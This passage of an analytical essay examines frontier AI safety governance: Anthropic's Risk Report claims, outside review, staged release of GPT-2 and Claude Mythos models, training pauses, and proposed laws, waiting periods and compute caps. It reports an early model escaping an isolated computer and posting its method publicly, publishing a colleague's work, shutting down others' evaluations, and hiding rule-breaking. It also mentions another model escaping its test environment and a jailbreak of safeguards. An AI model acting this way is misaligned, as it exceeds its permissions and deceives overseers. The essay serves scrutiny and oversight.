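All three concern things Anthropic's methods might fail to detect, which is also the main weakness of claim 1. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes a version of his objections without changing its conclusions. The higher rating partly addresses this complaint, but Anthropic doesn't show how much each limitation contributed to the rating.

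### What a larger run would need

Anthropic's current policy requires Risk Reports to cover only models already in use, so a report need not cover a model that Anthropic plans to train next month. A report must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that do large-scale research with full autonomy.

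Earlier versions of the argument also covered future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant the pilot's assessment to apply to them, within stated limits. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's early 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 had four general claims instead of eight. One was that any model trained in the near future under Anthropic's standard practices was relatively unlikely to have dangerous aims.

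That reasoning depends on the next model resembling the last one. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6 that Anthropic gave "less overall weight to this continuity argument" than before, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. A larger run is an attempt to produce another such jump, and the bigger the jump, the weaker the argument from earlier models becomes.

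| Claim | What might carry over to the larger model | What the lab would have to argue again |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No strong covert capabilities | The tests, if they are still hard enough | That the larger model won't gain these abilities during training |
| 2. Known faults do little harm | The list of faults | How much harm a more capable model could do with the same faults |
| 3. No hidden, pervasive misalignment | Some lessons from deliberately misaligned models | That the new data and rewards are sound; nobody can assess the model itself yet |
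| 4. Context-dependent faults do little harm | Very little | Nearly everything, since the argument relies on what present models can't do |
| 5. Safeguards would probably stop known and context-dependent faults | The monitoring system and the staff who respond | That the monitors can catch a more capable model |
| 6. Safeguards might stop pervasive misalignment | Very little | That they would work against a model that had already passed every test |
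| 7. The eight pathways are enough | The eight pathways | Whether greater ability opens new ones, including during training |
| 8. Nobody engineered the misalignment | The motives of staff and outsiders | Who prepares the code and data, especially if present models now do much of it |

Returning to the invented example, suppose that greater capability raises the chance of strong covert abilities from 5% to 20% and changes nothing else. The risk becomes

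0.8 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 3.7%

so one weaker claim nearly quadruples it.

The report's figures on automated research show how soon a claim about ability can become outdated. Anthropic tested whether its models could diagnose problems that its staff had already solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 54.8% of them, Mythos 5 on 50.3% and Model 2 on 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 is about 22 points short of that, but it scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers only somewhat less capable. Two more gains of that size would take a successor past 85%.

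Before Anthropic began using Model 2 internally, it held a shorter review, mostly discussions among key staff. The company acknowledges that most or all of the evidence in such a review comes from checkpoints older than the finished model. A lab planning a larger run has no checkpoints from that run yet, so to fill in the right-hand column of the table, it needs a written forecast, an inspection of the planned training, and a statement of which results would prove each claim wrong.

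### Approval and redactions

Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for gaps in its methods and evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted version. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Wide circulation and anonymous reporting are a useful check on false statements, since many readers will know the systems the report describes.

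Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly.

The policy requires a full external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

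When a full review takes place, the reviewers receive a nearly complete report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the reasoning, the evidence and the redactions, and may publish criticism that leaves out confidential details. The Board and the Trust may therefore receive the report, and Anthropic may act on it, before any outsider has commented. Anthropic hopes to reverse this order eventually.

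Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Gyges notes that past relationships of this kind would generally disqualify a financial auditor too.

Anthropic's plan for outside review of its Risk Reports has been in force since its November decision on the threshold for automated research. But the next regular report isn't due until mid-February 2027, six months after the last, and Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January. The company could start the run without publishing a new safety argument or having outsiders review one.

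### What outside reviewers have been able to see

METR has reviewed several of these documents, with varying access. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and a later revised draft. METR criticised the staff survey in the February Risk Report after seeing five passages missing from the public version and receiving answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR published two reviews of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned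 the Risk Report's methodology.

In the other review, METR drew on extensive internal data and questioned whether the July models were still below the threshold for automated research. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence and told METR it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

This is a reasonable motive, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase everyone's risk, but keeping the method private also helps a company stay ahead. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. Readers have one review they can read in full, by people who saw only Anthropic's document, and another by people who saw much more but couldn't publish most of what persuaded them.

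### How much weight the argument can bear

Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic used this one to reveal alarming facts it could have kept to itself. The most serious, according to The Next Web, is that filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Williams and Freund also welcome the reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. They value the coverage of internal models, and say that no other frontier company gives a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

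They also raise the objection that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it chooses the claims, gathers the evidence, decides what to redact and gives the final rating. Williams and Freund add that, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's work, an earlier version of the policy would have required an "affirmative case" that risks were acceptable. Anthropic no longer commits to writing one, although it recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument".

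Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. An outsider can also write the assessment, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An outside author has less reason to favour the company but still depends on it for access.

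Independence doesn't fix weak science. Much of Anthropic's argument is that dangerous misalignment is absent because nobody has found it, but researchers don't know how often their methods would miss it. Mowshowitz agreed with several of the claims but came away slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected better arguments. Defenders can reply that writing down even a weak argument helps, because critics can then find the weak step and ask for better evidence. This is a good reason to require labs to produce the document, but producing it isn't enough to justify approving a run.

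Anthropic's own record shows that such a document can be wrong about something important. The gap in the biological filters was still open when Anthropic published its February Risk Report, and the August report changed a February rating from "very low" to "low" in retrospect. Suppose that a lab's report puts the risk of a run at 0.1%, and that a reader sees a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk would be 5%. The reader's own estimate should be

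0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

About 85% of that figure comes from doubt about the argument. If the lab improved its safeguards enough to halve the 0.1%, the reader's estimate would fall only to about 0.55%. If outsiders with full access halved the doubt, the estimate would fall to about 0.35%.

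## Releasing a model in stages

A written safety argument includes predictions about how a model will behave in use, and a lab can check them by giving the model to a few people before it gives it to many. In a staged release, the lab widens access in steps, usually starting with a small group inside the company, then most of its staff, then selected outsiders, and finally the public. It decides whether to take each step based on what it learned from the last one. Staged release happens after pretraining, so a lab can't use it to judge whether it should have begun that run, but can use the results when deciding about the next one.

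### What each stage can show

Wider use reveals rarer failures. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks. Twenty testers who each give it 50 tasks a day have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure on the first day. Two thousand employees working at the same rate have a 63% chance. If the public gives the model 10 million tasks on the first day, it will fail about 100 times that day. The lab would much rather find this failure while only its employees are using the model, when it happens about once a day and somebody can investigate it.

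The size of each step matters too. A million clean tasks are compatible with a failure rate of up to about three in a million, so if the next stage involves 10 million tasks, the lab has to be prepared for as many as

10,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 30 failures

If it goes straight to a billion tasks, the figure is 3,000. This arithmetic applies only to accidents in similar work. Employees rarely try to attack a power station with the model, so their clean record is little evidence about deliberate misuse. The lab has to study misuse by hiring people to attack its safeguards.

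The last column of the table gives conditions that a judge could reasonably demand before access widens.

| Stage | What the lab learns | What it can still undo | What should be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small internal group | Whether the model has blatant faults, and whether the monitoring works | Nearly everything, unless someone steals the weights | The model has done long, realistic tasks under monitoring, and the monitors have caught faults that testers planted |
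| Wider internal use | Rare failures in real work, and how much the model speeds up research | Access, but not the research progress or all the code that others have built on | Staff have explained every serious incident, and the fixes have held up in later use |
| Trusted outside users | Uses the lab did not foresee, and what skilled people can get out of the model | Access, but not what users have already learned or copied | Safeguards have survived attacks by independent experts, and defenders have repaired the worst weaknesses the model exposed |
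| The public, on the lab's own servers | How determined people misuse the model, and failures too rare to see earlier | Access, but not harm already done | Before publishing the weights: the model would be acceptable with every safeguard removed |

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it. On 14 February, the company described the model but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the largest version, which had 1.5 billion, to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the largest on 5 November. Between stages, it shared the larger versions with selected researchers.

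OpenAI watched online communities for signs that people were planning to misuse GPT-2, and worked with four research institutions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Later, three versions of the model scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, from smallest to largest. The small difference between the two largest made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company did not consider that accurate enough to use alone.

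In November, OpenAI concluded that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Others objected that the delay stopped academics from checking the company's claims but would not stop a well-funded attacker from building a copy. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, supported the second objection by publishing their own version of the full model, which cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. The public could download something close to the full GPT-2 more than two months before OpenAI released it.

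Nine months without known misuse could mean that GPT-2 was harmless, that criminals had better tools, or that nobody noticed the misuse. Comparing the model sizes was more useful because it showed OpenAI how much each further step would add. But each step was irreversible. If researchers had discovered a serious danger in September, OpenAI could have withheld the largest version but could not have taken back the three already released.

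### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic's 2026 releases were easier to reverse because the company kept the weights and let people use the models on servers it could cut off.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff gained Mythos Preview | A 24-hour review found no sign of coherent harmful aims |
| Early April | About 50 organisations gained it | To give defenders a head start over attackers |
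| 2 June | Anthropic announced access for about 150 more, in over 15 countries | Attacks on their software could be catastrophic |
| 9 June | The public gained Fable 5; existing partners gained Mythos 5 | New safeguards were strong enough |
| 12 June | Everyone lost both | A US government order |
| 26 June to 1 July | Some US organisations regained Mythos 5, then the public regained Fable 5 | Government approval, after Anthropic had trained a new filter |
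| 9 November | The public gained Fable 5.2; vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 | Fable has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology |

Results during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company therefore held a model back from wide internal use for the first time. A team spent 24 hours running about a dozen assessments, which included replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no coherent harmful aims and recommended going ahead.

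The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Once staff were using early versions widely, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from an isolated computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Another early version published a colleague's internal work against that person's wishes. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule, apparently knowingly, and then tried to hide it.

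Anthropic says the review missed this because its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, a small group of testers used the model in too few ways, and the one-day limit encouraged them to look for blatant faults. In response, the company changed the model's training several times, and it saw no equally severe misbehaviour in the final version. Anthropic therefore learned something from wider internal use that it had not learned from its tests, early enough to improve the same model, but in doing so it exposed its own systems to a model whose risks it had misjudged.

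The public had no assessment of Mythos Preview during those six weeks. The newest published Risk Report covered nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

In April, Anthropic decided against a general release, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Through *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access for defensive work to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to others that maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Checking and repairing the flaws had become slower than finding them. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software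 could affect over 100 million people.

These are reasonable grounds for choosing partners, but the reasons for the public release are harder to follow. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 to everyone and said its safeguards were now robust enough. The final tests may have finished that week, but an outsider could not tell from the two announcements what had changed.

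Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate programs called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass these requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. They found none, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

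The earlier stages did not reveal everything about Mythos 5 either. Anthropic's assessment before release found about as little misbehaviour as in Opus 4.8, but partners had been given access to the model before it attacked a stranger's software project in AISI's July test.

### A release withdrawn after three days

On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A lab can therefore withdraw a model it hosts almost immediately, even at that scale, but not the answers people have already received. In this case, the withdrawal also took away a tool the defenders were using.

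The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Access returned on 1 July, and Fortune (2026) reported that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the decision.

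Anthropic has an interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. But the episode shows that nobody had agreed beforehand what sort of discovery should send a model back a stage. Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models for testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei goes further and proposes compulsory testing by outsiders. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release that poses unacceptable risks, but this power would not extend to training.

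### The two holds disclosed in November

Amodei's essay of 30 November disclosed two further delays, each to a different stage (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause was to last until the classifiers improved.

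It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Staff could use it only in limited ways while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The delay concerned what the model might do inside Anthropic, so better classifiers against public misuse would not have been enough to end it.

Separately from both holds, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, which does not exist yet, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that delay correctly, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted Amodei on it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the hold on general release. But Johnson treated the two holds and the pretraining delay as a single six-week delay to one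 model's release, and the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) could lead readers to the same mistake. The difference matters when judging a lab, because a company can hold back a finished model while training a stronger one, or delay a training run while selling everything it has already built.

The passage doesn't name the models or specify how good the classifiers or the monitoring must become. Both holds are still signs of caution, since they postponed revenue and limited the help that researchers got from the internal model. The hold on internal deployment is more unusual. In February, Anthropic allowed itself 24 hours to examine Mythos Preview before wide internal use, and the later delay suggests that it learned from what that review missed.

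### When the evidence reaches the next run

Findings from a release should affect the next training run, but some are more urgent than others. A lab can add classifiers after training, so weak classifiers alone need not delay pretraining, although a lab that can't release its current models safely has less reason to hurry towards a stronger one. Fixing weak security can't wait until after pretraining, because thieves could steal the first useful checkpoint. If the model misbehaves because of a faulty reward in post-training, the lab can correct the reward any time before the next model's post-training. If nobody knows why the model misbehaves, the lab can't be sure any later stage will fix the problem, so it should find the cause before pretraining.

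The Mythos dates show how easily evidence could come too late. Partners gained access six weeks after the staff did, and the public gained a model of the same class 15 weeks after the staff. Suppose a lab follows this timetable and starts a 12-week pretraining run on the day its staff receive the present model. The run will be half finished when the first partners gain access, and it will end three weeks before the public gains access. Whatever the public discovers can affect only the new model's post-training and use. If bad news arrives during the run, the lab can stop at a checkpoint, but managers may be tempted to explain an incident as a quirk of the old model, particularly if the new run is going well.

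One remedy is to delay pretraining until the previous model's release has reached a particular stage. A lab could require, for example, eight weeks of wide internal use with no serious incident left unexplained. Meanwhile, it could still use chips to serve customers or run small experiments. In a weaker version, the lab starts the run but stops it at a set checkpoint if the evidence hasn't arrived. Anthropic has said it will experiment with waiting two weeks before using new frontier models to train later ones, which would leave a little time for internal evidence to arrive.

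Requiring a lab to wait for the public stage before starting a larger run would often be too strict. A lab might have good reasons never to release a model generally, as with Mythos Preview. Public use also mostly provides evidence about misuse, which a lab can address late. Wide internal use provides the evidence about the model's own conduct, which a larger run is most likely to make worse in ways nobody can repair quickly.

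### Objections to staging

Releasing a model to a few users first, then to more, guards against misuse much better than against misalignment. A few employees are less likely to include a terrorist than the whole public is. But employees may also give a misaligned model more opportunity to do harm. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview worked heavily inside the company on research, model training and security, often as an autonomous agent, and that it had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the company was worried about. An Anthropic engineer gives a model far more opportunity to sabotage its successor than a typical member of the public does. If the model is misaligned, the early stages, which are meant to be cautious, may therefore be the most dangerous.

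A lab can reduce this problem by expanding the model's permissions in stages, as well as the group of people who can use it. The model might begin on isolated copies of the company's code, then suggest changes that a person has to approve, and work on training systems or security tools only after a long record of good behaviour. This deliberately slows the researchers down, but the lab also learns later how the model behaves with real power. Under any arrangement, the lab has to grant each permission without complete evidence of how the model will use it.

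Each additional partner organisation also raises the chance that access will leak. If each has a 1% chance of letting in somebody it shouldn't, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent, but it shows why the security requirements should become stricter as the list grows. A leaked password is much less serious than stolen weights, because the lab can spot unusual use and close the account. Since June, Anthropic has kept records of all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests.

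A more common complaint is that caution achieves little if rivals release similar models anyway. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, perhaps without good safeguards. That limits how long a restricted release can protect anyone, but defenders can use the time to repair software before attackers have the same tools. The number of flaws repaired is therefore a better reason to widen access than the number found. Competition also doesn't reduce what a lab learns about its own model. Even if a rival's release made restricting hacking tools pointless, Anthropic would still have been right to look for the incidents inside the company before it trained a successor.

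Published weights are the hardest case, because nobody can recall them and users can remove the safeguards. Releasing progressively larger versions, as OpenAI did, gives some warning about the next version but doesn't let the developer withdraw the last one. A developer that intends to publish weights can run the earlier stages on its own servers, with the safeguards removed for trusted testers, and publish only if it would accept the worst use they found. Even then, it is relying on what a few testers managed in a few months, while the public will have the model for years and better tools to use with it.

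## What to do when the case is not made

If a lab can't show that a larger run is safe enough, someone has to stop or delay the run. They have to specify which work stops, which work may continue and what must change before the run begins, because a lab can pause one activity and make up the time through another.

### Who can stop a run

The engineers on duty can stop a run fastest, by halting it at a checkpoint if their company's rules allow. They can respond to an alarm, but they don't decide whether a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars should begin. At Anthropic, that decision belongs mainly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. People in these roles have the best information about the run and also the strongest commercial reasons to go ahead.

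A board is further from the daily pressure, but its formal powers may cover only release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its board's Safety and Security Committee could order safety measures, up to halting the release of a model. This power affects training indirectly, because a company has less reason to build a model it may not be able to sell. But a lab that wants the model mainly as a better research assistant could still train it and use it only internally.

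Governments can act against a company's wishes. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. But those models were already in use, and current laws give officials much less say over a model that doesn't exist yet.

### What the law requires before training

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The framework has to explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights. The law doesn't require a developer to get permission before training starts or to show anyone a safety argument for the run.

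One provision could still affect training, because it lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework, including any promise in it to halt a run. But the fine is small compared with the cost of the run, and the provision gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same pattern but gives companies less time to report incidents. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though not training them. The final version dropped the ban.

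Amodei once called transparency laws like these the right place to start. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that this was too slow given his own estimate that very powerful AI was one or two years away. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding rules.

European rules cover more of the development process. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that learns a model will pass 10^25 training operations, possibly before training ends, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to test models at set points during development, and to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Each company judges the risks itself, and its full report on the model is due only around the time of release. The Commission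 can restrict or recall a model that is on the market.

According to Amodei, the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. An evaluator can report that a run looks dangerous but can't stop it, and Amodei now proposes legislation that would let the government do so. The decision to begin a run in the United States currently rests almost entirely with the company.

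### Anthropic's delayed run

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, because it wanted better security and alignment first. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision.

The delay stopped one activity. Anthropic went on selling its existing models, and Rojas reports that it also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (the running of finished models) to safety work for the indefinite future. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining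 for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). A hundred people working for six weeks provide

100 × 6 = 600 weeks of work

or nearly 12 years of one person's time. This may be worth more than the delay itself, particularly if they stay after January.

The same report describes highly restricted computing environments for training and running the most sensitive models, which should make the weights harder to steal. 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) adds that Anthropic is using Claude to write more of its own software, to depend less on other companies' code. To improve alignment, the company is cleaning up its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. It has also begun to assess how major new algorithms affect alignment and monitoring before it uses them in training. These alignment measures address training mistakes that testers might otherwise discover only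 in the finished model.

Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That number doesn't show how many remain, but a second search could give an estimate. Suppose an independent team looks for flaws that existed before the clean-up and finds 500, of which 450 are already on Anthropic's list. The list then covers about 90% of them, so the original total was about

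18,000 ÷ 0.9 = 20,000

and about 2,000 remain. The true number is higher if both teams overlook the same kinds of flaw, and a single serious flaw can matter more than a thousand trivial ones.

Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published what would satisfy it. The people who want the new model will therefore judge whether the work is finished, and outsiders will have no standard to hold them to. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by naming the tests in advance and letting its embedded evaluators publish the results before pretraining begins.

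Outsiders also can't be sure how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. That is a reasonable argument that Anthropic didn't lie outright, but a weaker argument that the delay didn't just happen to be convenient. Records of how Anthropic used its chips before and during the delay would be better evidence.

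The decision may not have been purely proactive. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, cites press reports, one of them from October, that outside security researchers had gained access to Anthropic's systems. Amodei's statement could still be true if the company doesn't count these as incidents, but the reports make it seem less likely that Anthropic foresaw the need for better security.

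### OpenAI's response

OpenAI published its own call for restraint the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on safety standards for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to limit how far such systems may exceed human intelligence and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before AI crossed each new capability threshold. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity lose control over its own future.

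This is close to Amodei's position in principle, but the limit would be hard to define. Current models already outperform experts at some tasks and do worse than beginners at others, so there is no single distance from human intelligence to measure.

第一财经 reports no matching delay to a future run. OpenAI instead disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to do safety work, a real competitive setback. Altman had accepted such a setback that month, saying that shifting attention to safety would be worth it to maintain confidence in US companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) had already reported a pause in frontier training on 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. This may be the same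 pause that OpenAI disclosed or a separate one.

Anthropic also paused training late that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited both companies' pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that over 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed by early August. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. The AI commentator known as Roon welcomed the pauses but wanted the companies to act before an incident next time, which Anthropic came closer to doing with its November delay.

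### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Amodei announced the delay together with a five-part outline for a US law on frontier AI. Each part would affect what a company does before it releases a model.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
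2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside assessors roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors.
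5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would slow development, either by limiting the computation that companies spend on AI research or by blocking the training or use of models whose safeguards had not kept up.

The second part goes well beyond Amodei's June 2026 proposal, which would have let the government block only deployment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the wider power, although he expects that officials will have to make disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

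He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says companies that obey it should still be open to lawsuits for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. Liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers the law doesn't cover, but it can't do much about a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

### Waiting periods

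A waiting period is a set time after training during which a company may not use a new model to make later models more capable. The company can still release the model or begin another training run. Amodei intends the waiting period to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without people understanding the process.

Amodei proposes that the law set a period of 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. Lotz reports that Anthropic's rule applies after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier". The rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment. The Straits Times notes that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

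The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it speeds up research by a factor of s, a wait of w days costs about

w × (1 − 1/s) days

because researchers continue to work at the old speed. If the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, a 14-day wait costs 2.8 days. If it makes research twice as fast, the same wait costs seven days. The losses also add up. Five models in a row that each bring a 1.25-fold improvement would cost 14 days in total, because each one arrives later than it otherwise would.

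A waiting period is mild when AI helps little with the research and becomes stricter as AI takes over more of it. It also gives testers a couple of weeks with a model before that model can alter its successor's code or data.

The rule is easy to weaken, though. A lab could improve its research model in many small steps and argue that none of them advances the frontier. It could also describe work as alignment research even if that work makes the next model more capable. An evaluator who can see which models employees use, and for what, could catch the more obvious cases.

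### Caps on computation for AI research

An AI R&D compute cap limits the computation a developer may spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and argues for slowing it. Each company would first record every job on its chips, including who ran it and which model and data it used. It would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities and convert hours on different chips into a common unit. Finally, an independent auditor would check the totals, and the company would publish them.

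In one illustration, a company spends 64% of its computation on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under a cap, it would move most of the capabilities share to serving customers, safeguards and safety research. The chips would stay in use and could earn money, which makes this cheaper than leaving them idle.

If the cap is a share of the company's computation, it loosens as the company buys more chips. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 15% reduces it by a factor of

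64 ÷ 15 ≈ 4.3

If the company's total computation triples every year, the amount it uses for such research returns to its old level after about 16 months. Westover mentions a version without this weakness, in which each company may use at most 10% of what it used at the end of 2026, however much it grows.

Sorting the jobs is the hardest part. Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that many cases are borderline. Their strict definition closes a loophole, but it also restricts useful safety research. They are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

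The audited records would be useful even without a cap. They could show whether a company that announced a delay was using its chips for something else, which is the question readers raised about Anthropic.

### How much time each measure buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated how far each measure would set back AI progress.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive | Other research continues |
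| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Companies keep the rule throughout the period of fastest progress |
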